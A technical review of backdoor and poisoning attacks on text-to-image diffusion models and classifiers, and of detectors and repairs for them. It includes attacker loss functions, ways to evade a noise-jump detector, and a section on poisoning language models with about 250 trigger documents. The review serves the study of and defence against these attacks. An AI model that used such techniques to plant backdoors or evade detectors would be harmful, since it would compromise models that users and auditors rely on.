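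T2IShield did better than chance mainly against VillanDiffusion, the only attack in the table that replaces the whole picture. The patch attacks are versions of BadT2I and change only part of the picture. A competitor made these measurements of T2IShield, but they are consistent with the benchmark's attention maps.

### Jumps in the predicted noise

TNC-Detect is meant for an auditor who cannot inspect a company's weights. The company supplies a log of the denoiser's noise predictions for each prompt, and the auditor measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

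TNCₜ(c) = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ(c) and ε̂ₜ₋₁(c)

Here c is the prompt and ε̂ₜ(c) is the predicted noise at step t. With a clean prompt, predictions at neighbouring steps differ little. A trigger pulls the image towards the attacker's target, which can make the prediction change suddenly from one step to the next.

To decide what counts as a jump, the auditor runs 500 clean prompts and calculates the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of TNC at each step. The limit is

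τₜ = μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

where kₜ is 2.5 at the step with the largest standard deviation and 6 at the step with the smallest, with values in between for the others. The detector flags a prompt if TNC exceeds the limit at any step it checks. Generation takes 50 steps, counted down from 50, and the detector checks those down to step 20.

Checking so many steps increases the risk of a false alarm. If TNC followed a normal distribution and the steps were independent, a constant k of 2.5 would flag about 0.6 per cent of clean prompts at each step, and about one in six over the whole range. A constant k of 6 would almost never flag a clean prompt but would miss many triggers in the early steps, where the predictions vary most. The researchers found that the variable limit was more accurate on average than any constant they tried.

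An average accuracy of 86 per cent means about 140 mistakes in 1,000 prompts. The study does not report how many of these are false alarms and how many are missed triggers. In ordinary use, nearly all prompts are clean, so the detector's usefulness would depend largely on its false alarm rate. The method also works only if someone uses the trigger. If an auditor's logs contain only clean prompts, there will be no jump to detect, even if the model is badly compromised.

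Detection adds little computation, because the model produces these predictions anyway. The study reports an average of 8.3 denoiser steps per prompt, compared with 7 for NaviT2I, 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, which generates four pictures. This average is presumably for flagged prompts, since the detector must check every step down to 20 before it can clear a prompt.

On Stable Diffusion XL, the average accuracy over four attacks was 79 per cent. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer and does not predict noise directly, so the researchers changed the method to compare successive noisy latents. This version got 81 per cent on the two patch attacks, while NaviT2I did no better than chance.

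### Attacks designed to evade the detector

*Backdoor Sentinel* also tests its detector against attackers who know how it works. One of them adds a penalty for jumps to the loss when training the backdoor:

L = L_backdoor + α · Σₜ ‖ε̂ₜ − ε̂ₜ₋₁‖²

A larger α made the backdoor harder to detect but degraded the pictures, with and without the trigger, which is a problem for an attacker who wants people to use the model. The penalty also suppresses normal changes between steps. It might do less damage if it applied only to triggered prompts, and only when their changes exceeded the level seen with clean prompts.

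An attacker could also confine the backdoor to the steps that the detector doesn't check. When the researchers trained the two patch backdoors only at timesteps 0 to 400 out of 1,000, the end of generation, neither worked. Both worked every time when trained at timesteps 400 to 1,000, but the detector then reached accuracies of 93 and 94 per cent. The researchers say the late-step backdoors failed because those steps adjust only fine detail. A backdoor that changed texture or added a faint watermark might still work in those steps, but they did not test one.

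A user can also accidentally make the detector less accurate by changing the guidance setting, which most image generators have. This setting controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture, and it affects the size of the predicted noise. When the auditor's clean baseline used a guidance of 7.5 and the user chose another value, detection accuracy fell sharply, while the backdoor still worked every time. Using a separate baseline for each setting restored the accuracy.

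### Rewriting the prompt

A defender can skip detection and alter every prompt before it reaches the text encoder, in the hope of breaking any trigger it contains. This requires no access to the weights. An early method, Textual Perturbation (2024), can replace words with synonyms, translate the prompt into Spanish, convert foreign letters to similar Latin ones, or randomly delete, swap and insert characters. PEPPER (Chew, Lu and colleagues, November 2025), from largely the same researchers, also rewrites the prompt.

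Lin and colleagues tested the synonym version of Textual Perturbation on backdoors that turn dogs into cats. GPT-4o again judged the pictures.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Other details before | Other details after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 97% | 100% | 6% | 8% |
| Textual inversion | 89% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| EvilEdit | 61% | 45% | 85% | 90% |
| BadT2I | 40% | 83% | 82% | 67% |

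Replacing words with synonyms helped against textual inversion and EvilEdit, whose triggers contain ordinary words. RickRolling's trigger is a single unusual letter, which can remain when other words are replaced. The benchmark did not use the version of the defence that converts foreign letters, which would be the obvious countermeasure. Against BadT2I, whose trigger is an invisible character, the defence doubled the attack's success, possibly because the synonym described the requested dog less clearly and so conflicted less with the attack's target, a cat.

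Rewriting also affects prompts without a trigger, because the model draws what the new prompt describes. The effect was negligible in these tests, where accuracy on clean prompts changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. It was severe for the text version of VillanDiffusion, a model of celebrity faces, whose FID rose from 29 to 139. The benchmark does not include PEPPER, so these figures indicate only what kind of fidelity loss to look for there. A more thorough rewrite is more likely to break an unknown trigger, but also more likely to change what the user wanted.

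### Editing and retraining the model

After detecting a triggered prompt, T2IShield masks the prompt's tokens to find the trigger, then edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty string. It can make this edit with existing concept-editing tools such as ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, or UCE, which changes the denoiser's cross-attention weights.

In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, T2IShield reduced the success rate of all five dog-to-cat attacks to zero. But accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero for all five, from between 71 and 84 per cent, which would have made the repaired models useless. Identical results for five different attacks could also be due to a fault in the test, such as a setting that blanked every picture. Lin and colleagues do not explain the results, which are therefore poor evidence for or against T2IShield.

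*Backdoor Sentinel* proposes a repair that doesn't need to locate the trigger, called TNC-Detox. The company starts with a single flagged prompt and asks the language model DeepSeek-R1 for 100 longer prompts that contain the original unchanged, so the trigger is in all of them. A clean reference model and the compromised model each draw a picture for every prompt. Training then minimises

‖ε̂(x_ref,t) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂(x_ref,t), ε̂(x_poison,t))

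where x_ref,t and x_poison,t are the two pictures with noise added, and ε̂ is the compromised model's prediction for the triggered prompt. The first term teaches the model to treat the triggered prompt as the reference model does. The second pushes its predictions for the clean and poisoned pictures in different directions. Training uses only the range of timesteps in which the detector found jumps, and takes about three minutes on an A100 GPU.

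The next table gives the attack success rates before and after each repair and the average FID on clean prompts, which compares the generated images with those of a clean model.

| Repair | Patch, one-token trigger | Patch, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | DreamBooth | FID, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 43.0 |
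| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 42.4 |

UCE stopped three of the four attacks but seriously damaged normal pictures. Erasing a trigger can be the wrong repair. In this test of the EvilEdit attack, the trigger phrase "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Making the phrase equivalent to an empty string removes the zebra but doesn't bring back the dog. TNC-Detox instead uses the reference pictures to teach the model what the phrase should produce.

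TNC-Detox worsened FID for three of the attacks, raising it by between 4 and 8 points. The average doesn't show this because FID fell by almost 20 points for DreamBooth, which had badly damaged the model before the repair. In a separate test, the repaired model's ability to draw in the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Japanese woodblock prints fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The repair requires a clean reference model, which the company could use instead of the poisoned one. According to the study, a company may still prefer to repair its own model because it has fine-tuned it on private data and wants to keep the result. The experiments used publicly available models with a backdoor added, so they do not show how much private training survives the repair. When the researchers repaired Stable Diffusion XL using the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, attack success rates still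 fell to between 0 and 5.5 per cent.

### What disabling the trigger leaves behind

A backdoor in the text encoder can also distort prompts that contain no trigger. In an appendix to *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu argue that methods such as T2IShield leave this semantic drift in place. The edit aims to make the trigger equivalent to an empty prompt, and nothing in that aim moves the vectors of other prompts back. For a prompt x without the trigger, they expect

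f_mit(x) ≈ f_bd(x)

where f_mit is the encoder after the repair and f_bd the backdoored one. A request for a "grayscale photo" that came out in colour before the repair would then still come out in colour, although the attack success rate had dropped to zero.

Chen and Zhu infer this from what the methods optimise and report no drift scores for a repaired encoder. The conclusion needs no experiment for UCE or prompt rewriting, because neither changes the text encoder and so every vector keeps the drift it had. ReFACT edits the encoder and could move neighbouring prompts in either direction. It hardly changed the FID on clean prompts in the *Backdoor Sentinel* tests, which fits the argument, but those backdoors were in the denoiser, and an average over general prompts would hide a local change. A direct test would be to apply ReFACT to an encoder with the black-and-white backdoor and measure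 the drift of black-and-white prompts again.

Some newer repairs could preserve the drift by design. SKD-CAG (2025), which requires the defender to know the trigger, trains the model to respond to a triggered prompt as the poisoned model responds to the same prompt without the trigger. If the poisoned model already draws that clean prompt incorrectly, the training copies the error.

Chen and Zhu recommend aligning the damaged encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts, while keeping the embeddings of prompts with similar meanings close together. For a standard CLIP encoder, downloading the original again is easier and removes all the drift. Alignment would mainly help a developer who had trained the encoder further and wanted to keep the changes.

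### Poison without a trigger

After a Nightshade attack, an ordinary word such as "dog" produces the wrong picture, so there is no hidden phrase to reconstruct or erase. Ding and colleagues studied how to repair a model that had imploded after 500 concepts were poisoned. They first considered filtering the training data by CLIP score, but a filter strict enough to remove half of the poisoned pairs would also have removed 21 per cent of the clean ones. They then trained the model further on clean pairs. The table shows its accuracy.

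| Clean pairs used | All concepts | Unpoisoned concepts | Poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 55% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| 30,000 | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| Original clean model | 90% | 90% | n/a |

Training on 30,000 clean pairs recovered only half of the accuracy lost to 20,000 poisoned pairs. More than half of this improvement came from the first 5,000 clean pairs. Poisoned and unpoisoned concepts recovered at about the same rate, which suggests that the training repaired a general fault more than it corrected individual words.

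Ding and colleagues recommend returning to a clean copy of the model, but they did not compare the time and computation this takes with what this training requires. Restoring a saved copy takes minutes and brings back the original accuracy. However, the developer loses everything the model has learned since the copy was saved and must remove the poison from the new data before repeating the update.

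Returning to a clean copy also requires having one and recognising it. Someone who downloads a poisoned model may have no earlier version, and a developer who trained on poisoned data from the start has only partly trained copies to return to. If the damage persists once it appears, a developer who knows one affected word can find the last good copy by testing the middle saved copy and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five tests for 32 copies. A developer who doesn't know which word to test must check many concepts separately.

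Targeted retraining might repair a single damaged concept without reverting the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* provides the closest precedent. It used 100 reference pictures to restore the dog in "beautiful dog" after an EvilEdit attack. But Nightshade also damages the concepts nearest to its target, so the retraining would have to cover those too. Nobody appears to have published a test of this repair on a model poisoned with Nightshade.

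## Which findings about poisoned classifiers carry over

Nightshade, backdoor triggers and several detection methods grew out of earlier research on image classifiers. A classifier outputs a label instead of an image, so the same poisoned pair can affect it differently than it affects a diffusion model. For example, cat images labelled "dog" train a generator to draw cats when prompted for dogs, whereas they train a classifier to label some cats as dogs.

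### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to poison a classifier with pictures that have correct labels. The attacker picks a target t that the classifier should get wrong, such as one particular photograph of a fish, and a base picture b from the class it should choose instead, such as a dog. The poison is the picture x that minimises

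‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. The second term keeps x looking like the dog, so a reviewer labels it as a dog. Training on x then shifts the boundary between the classes until x counts as a dog, and the fish, which has nearly the same features, often ends up on the same side.

Nightshade's objective has the same first term as that of Shafahi and colleagues, with a generated anchor image in place of the target. It replaces the squared pixel distance, which penalises every change, with a perceptual limit that penalises only changes above a budget. The larger difference is that Shafahi and colleagues wanted to change the label a classifier gives to a single picture, whereas Nightshade has to change everything a model draws for a word.

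In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a trained network, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to tell 900 dogs from 900 fish. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, adding a single poisoned picture each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They warn that this success rate is not typical, because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Xu and colleagues later tested feature collision on CIFAR-10, also with frozen layers. It succeeded for only 28 per cent of the targets they expected to be easy and 1 per cent of those they expected to be hard.

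When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, a single poison no longer worked. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog again had the features of a frog, and the boundary between the classes hardly moved. The attack then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint watermark of the target, and succeeded in up to 60 per cent of cases.

A latent diffusion model normally resembles the case that is easier to attack, since its image encoder stays frozen and can't learn to correct the misleading latents. The experiment that trained all layers suggests that training the encoder alongside the denoiser, as REPA-E does, would weaken such attacks.

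The attacker also needs suitable features to target. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model, and treats differences between feature extractors as an obstacle. Nightshade transferred better than this suggests, since poison made with one generator usually worked on another. But poison designed for a classifier may have little effect on a generator. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on correctly captioned pictures that contained a visible trigger and noise meant to raise a classifier's loss. The model reproduced the trigger but never drew the wrong object.

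Feature collision carries over to latent diffusion models when the attacker targets a suitable encoder, but it does not explain Nightshade's success on DeepFloyd, which has no such encoder.

### Triggers in the training pictures

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors into classifiers by adding a small mark, the trigger, to some training pictures and changing their labels. In their best-known example, the network classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on normal signs fell by less than 1 per cent. When they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25 per cent. Their attacker trains the network for a customer and may change any part of the process, but the method relies mainly on altered data.

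Most early backdoors for diffusion models also required a special loss or noising process. Pan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) tested whether altering the training data alone would be enough. They added a trigger to pictures from several classes and gave all of them the caption of one target class. For example, a picture of a church with a black-and-white square on it received the caption "A photo of a garbage truck". The pictures of real garbage trucks had no trigger.

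They trained a small pixel-based model from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet, and on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 pictures each. All the training used the normal loss. One trigger was the square, and the other was a faint picture of Hello Kitty. The next table describes 1,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the target's prompt after training with the square. The third column is calculated from the class sizes, assuming ImageNette's classes are equally large.

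| Dataset | Poison rate | Poison among training pictures with the target's caption | Generated: trigger and wrong object | Generated: trigger and right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

Because all the poison shares one caption, a poison rate of 10 per cent means that about half of the pictures with that caption are poisoned. The share of wrong objects in the output is only somewhat higher than that, as one would expect from a model that learns the mix of pictures belonging to a caption. The last column is more surprising, because the training data contained no garbage truck with a trigger. Pan and colleagues call the overall increase "trigger amplification". It was stronger at higher guidance settings, perhaps because guidance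 exaggerates the features that distinguish one prompt's pictures from the rest, and the trigger occurred with only one caption.

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, most generated pictures with a trigger showed the right object. Wrong objects became more common than right ones at about 5 per cent. Prompts for other classes still worked normally, and the clean and poisoned models both had an FID of 22.9 on ImageNette.

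The BadNets finding holds in part for diffusion models. Altered data alone can corrupt a generator, but the same method does not hide the damage. A BadNets classifier behaves normally unless the trigger is in its input. In Pan and colleagues' models, the trigger appears in the output instead, and anyone who asks for a garbage truck may get a church. An attacker who wants the behaviour to stay hidden has to put a trigger in the captions, as the *Silent Branding Attack* did with the phrase "4K, high quality".

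Control over the loss seems to help an attacker fairly little. Pan and colleagues compared their attack with BadT2I on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, aiming to produce a cat with a patch. With half of the data poisoned, 53 per cent of the pictures from their attack showed the patch and the wrong animal, compared with 58 per cent for BadT2I.

### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

Developers sometimes use a generator to make training pictures for a classifier. Pan and colleagues found that pictures from a poisoned generator can be safer to train on than the dataset used to train the generator. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the poisoned dataset and another on the same number of generated pictures. The table shows how often each classifier assigned a test picture with the trigger to the attacker's class. The warping trigger slightly distorts the whole picture.

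| Dataset and trigger | Original data, 1% poison | Generated data, 1% poison | Original data, 5% poison | Generated data, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warping | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
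| Caltech15, warping | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

The paper claims that attack success falls below 2 per cent at a poison rate of 1 per cent. This is true for all three triggers on ImageNette but only for the square on Caltech15. The classifiers also became less accurate on clean pictures, by 2.5 to 8 percentage points on ImageNette and 9 to 12.5 on Caltech15.

Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the mix of generated pictures. At low poison rates, most pictures with a trigger show the right object, so their labels are correct and should not mislead a classifier. But a trigger that appears only on garbage trucks still predicts the label "garbage truck", and a classifier could learn to rely on it.

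*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack through a published generator, which a victim downloads and uses for inpainting to make training pictures. While training the generator, the attacker adds a small pattern to the noise in a limited range of timesteps and links it to malicious pictures for one class only. When the victim later requests that class, a fraction of the results contain a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels, even though nobody has put a trigger into the starting noise.

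The experiments covered three versions of the attack. In the same-class version, the pictures with the square show the class the victim requested, so their labels are correct. In the all-to-one version, the pictures with the square show any other class, so a classifier can learn that the square overrides everything else. The table gives the share of test pictures with the square that the resulting classifier assigned to the attacker's class. The first figure in each pair is for the original sampler and the second is for DDIM. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and CALISA is a new set of Canadian and American ones.

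| Dataset | No attack | Same-class | All-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12% / 11% | 96% / 49% | 95% / 69% |
| GTSRB | 4% / 3% | 28% / 18% | 99% / 79% |
| CALISA | 2% / 1% | 64% / 29% | 87% / 97% |

In the all-to-one attack, only 6 to 18 per cent of the pictures of the requested class contained the square. That was enough to give the classifier a strong backdoor. The accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 5 percentage points according to the paper's table of results. (Its text gives about 12 per cent for CIFAR-10, perhaps in comparison with a classifier trained on real pictures.)

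In the one-to-one version of the attack, the square is meant to change the label only for pictures of one class. The measured success rate was as high as 100 per cent, but the classifiers also mislabelled pictures of other classes that contained the square. Aiken and colleagues conclude that this version does not yet work.

The same-class results contradict the idea that correctly labeled pictures with triggers are harmless. Pan and colleagues may have avoided the problem on ImageNette because their classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes the same ten classes, and so were less likely to rely on a shortcut. The two studies also differ in who controls the generator. In one, a developer trains it normally on slightly poisoned data, and in the other, an attacker designs it to pass on a backdoor.

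A diffusion model can also act as a classifier. It predicts the noise in a picture once for each class name and chooses the name that gives the smallest error. Pan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poison. The square trigger succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for a standard classifier. The rate fell to 14 per cent when they ignored the 10 per cent of values with the largest errors, which tend to lie in the trigger. With 10 per cent poison, the version that kept all the values gave almost no protection, and the trigger succeeded in 99 per cent of cases.

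### Shares of the data and numbers of pictures

Studies of classifiers usually give the amount of poison as a share of the whole dataset. Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons, or 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and Xu and colleagues mostly used 500, or 1 per cent. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, these amounts equal 1 and 10 per cent of one class. When Shan and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, Nightshade needed poison equal to 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to its target. As shares of the relevant pictures, these amounts are fairly similar, although making a classifier mislabel one picture is a smaller task than corrupting what a model generates for a word.

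Research on language models suggests a different rule, that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase.

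Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 for every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. Success also depended on the number of poisoned samples when the trigger switched the output from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning instead of the initial training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

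This seems to conflict with Nightshade, where the number of poisoned pictures had to rise in proportion to the number of related clean ones. The choice of trigger probably explains the difference. Ordinary text almost never contains the attacker's phrase, so adding clean documents does not teach the model a competing response to it, whereas adding clean pictures of dogs does teach a generator what "dog" means. If so, a constant number of poisoned pictures might be enough to plant a rare phrase in a text-to-image model of any size, but not to corrupt a common word.

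Testing the constant-number rule for rare triggers would require training generators of several sizes on increasingly large datasets, each with the same number of poisoned pairs. Neither the Nightshade study nor Lin and colleagues' benchmark includes such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Shan and colleagues' experiment with extra clean pictures comes closest, but it used one small model and no rare trigger. The rule fails for common words, at least in that model, but is best treated as untested for rare triggers.

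### Detection that relies on labels

Two well-known methods search a classifier's training data for backdoors after training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes that a classifier gives poisoned and clean pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, it labels a deer "deer" because of the animal's shape, but gives a frog with a trigger that label because of the trigger. The method collects the last hidden layer's activations for all pictures with one label, reduces them to fewer dimensions and divides them into two clusters. If the clusters are clearly separate, one may consist of poisoned pictures.

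*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for the same difference in the covariance of the features. For each label, it finds v₁, the direction in which the features vary most. The score of picture j is the size of its projection onto that direction,

sⱼ = |(hⱼ − h̄) · v₁|

where hⱼ is the picture's feature vector and h̄ the average for the label. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, the shared trigger pulls the poisoned samples together and away from the rest of their class, so they score highly. In the 2018 experiments, removing them often eliminated all the poison.

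An example with invented numbers shows why the method handles each label separately. Suppose a dataset has ten labels with 1,000 pictures each, and 100 of the pictures labelled "deer" are poisoned. If the poisoned features lie 5 units from those of the real deer, they add 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25 to the label's variance in that direction. If the real deer's features have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison determines v₁. Over the whole dataset, the poisoned pictures add only about 0.01 × 0.99 × 5² = 0.25. A clean class that lies 5 units from the others would add 2.25, so v₁ would probably separate trucks from animals and miss the poison.

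Activation clustering checks whether the samples in each class split into two groups, but captions do not sort pictures into classes. Almost every picture has a caption of its own, and "a dog beside a red car" could belong with the dogs or the cars. A developer could group pictures by the nouns in their captions or by the similarity of their text vectors, but many clean groups would also split in two, as pictures captioned "crane" would split into birds and machines. Clean groups cause false alarms even with proper labels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering rated many clean sets as more suspicious than sets with backdoor samples. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can also miss poisoned samples when a subtle trigger, such as a single pixel,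 leaves their features too close to those of clean samples.

The developer would also have to choose which features to compare. Nightshade's alterations barely change CLIP's features. They do change the latents, but the latents also encode layout, colour and fine detail, which probably vary more than anything the poison adds. Features from inside the trained denoiser would be closest to those used in the original methods. Shan and colleagues' gradient filter used information from the model but did not group the pictures by concept. It seems nobody has tested whether either method can work with ordinary captions.

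Other detectors do carry over when the captions are only class names. Pan and colleagues applied three of them to the poisoned training pictures and to pictures from the poisoned generator. One, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of a picture that still produces the classifier's answer, which is very small if a trigger is responsible. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). It was higher for the generated pictures than for the training pictures in all 54 comparisons, though the smallest gain was 0.001. With the Hello Kitty trigger and 5 per cent poison on ImageNette, Cognitive Distillation's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77.

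Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger number of triggers among the generated pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC does not depend on how common the poison is. The generated triggers may be easier to recognise, or the classifier that labelled the generated pictures may have missed the faint triggers. Finding poison in the output also does not identify the training files that caused it, so a developer would still need to search for them.

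### Predicting which targets are hard to poison

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, trying to get each one classified as each of the other nine classes. The average success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks succeeded every time and 17 per cent succeeded in fewer than four out of ten attempts.

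To predict this without running an attack, they trained M clean classifiers for N epochs each and recorded how often the prediction for a picture x was correct:

EPA = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ [fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

The bracket is 1 if classifier m gives the right label y after epoch n, and 0 otherwise. A picture with a high EPA (ergodic prediction accuracy) gets the right label early in training and keeps it. For planes, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and 94 per cent against the 50 with the lowest. The size of the step in the classifier's weights that would change the label to a particular wrong class also helped to predict which class was easiest to reach.

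These predictions are less reliable outside the extremes. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, EPA did not consistently predict success. In one test, the attack worked on 66 per cent of high-EPA pictures and 25 per cent of low-EPA ones, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They suspect the classifiers had too few pictures per class to learn stable predictions.

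The study's only evidence on diffusion models is a few disguised pictures in its appendix, which suggest that difficulty varies between targets in generators too. But the researchers did not calculate any of their measures for a diffusion model, and EPA has no direct equivalent there because a prompt has no single correct picture. One could instead record how early in clean training a model's pictures of a concept become recognisable, and check whether the concepts it learns late are easier to corrupt. For now, the best predictor with experimental support is Shan and colleagues' count of related clean pictures.

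| Finding about classifiers or language models | Evidence from diffusion models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision works with correct labels | Nightshade and disguised pictures work on latent models; success on DeepFloyd lacks an explanation | Holds in part |
| Noise designed against a classifier can install a clean-label backdoor | Pan and colleagues got the trigger but no wrong objects | Fails |
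| Altered data alone can install a backdoor | Pan and colleagues got wrong objects and visible triggers from ordinary prompts | Holds in part |
| Poisoned training pictures give a classifier a backdoor, here with a generator supplying them | Aiken and colleagues succeeded with all-to-one attacks but not with one-to-one attacks | Holds in part |
| A small share of the data is enough | Nightshade needed 2 per cent of related clean pictures in a small model | Holds in part |
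| A near-constant number of samples is enough at any scale | The number grew with clean data for common words; no known test with rare triggers | Fails for common words, untested for rare triggers |
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures find poison | No known test with ordinary captions | Untested |
| Other trigger detectors find poison | Pan and colleagues tested three, using class names as captions | Holds in part |
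| Clean training predicts which targets are hard to poison | Xu and colleagues show a few examples without using their measures | Untested |
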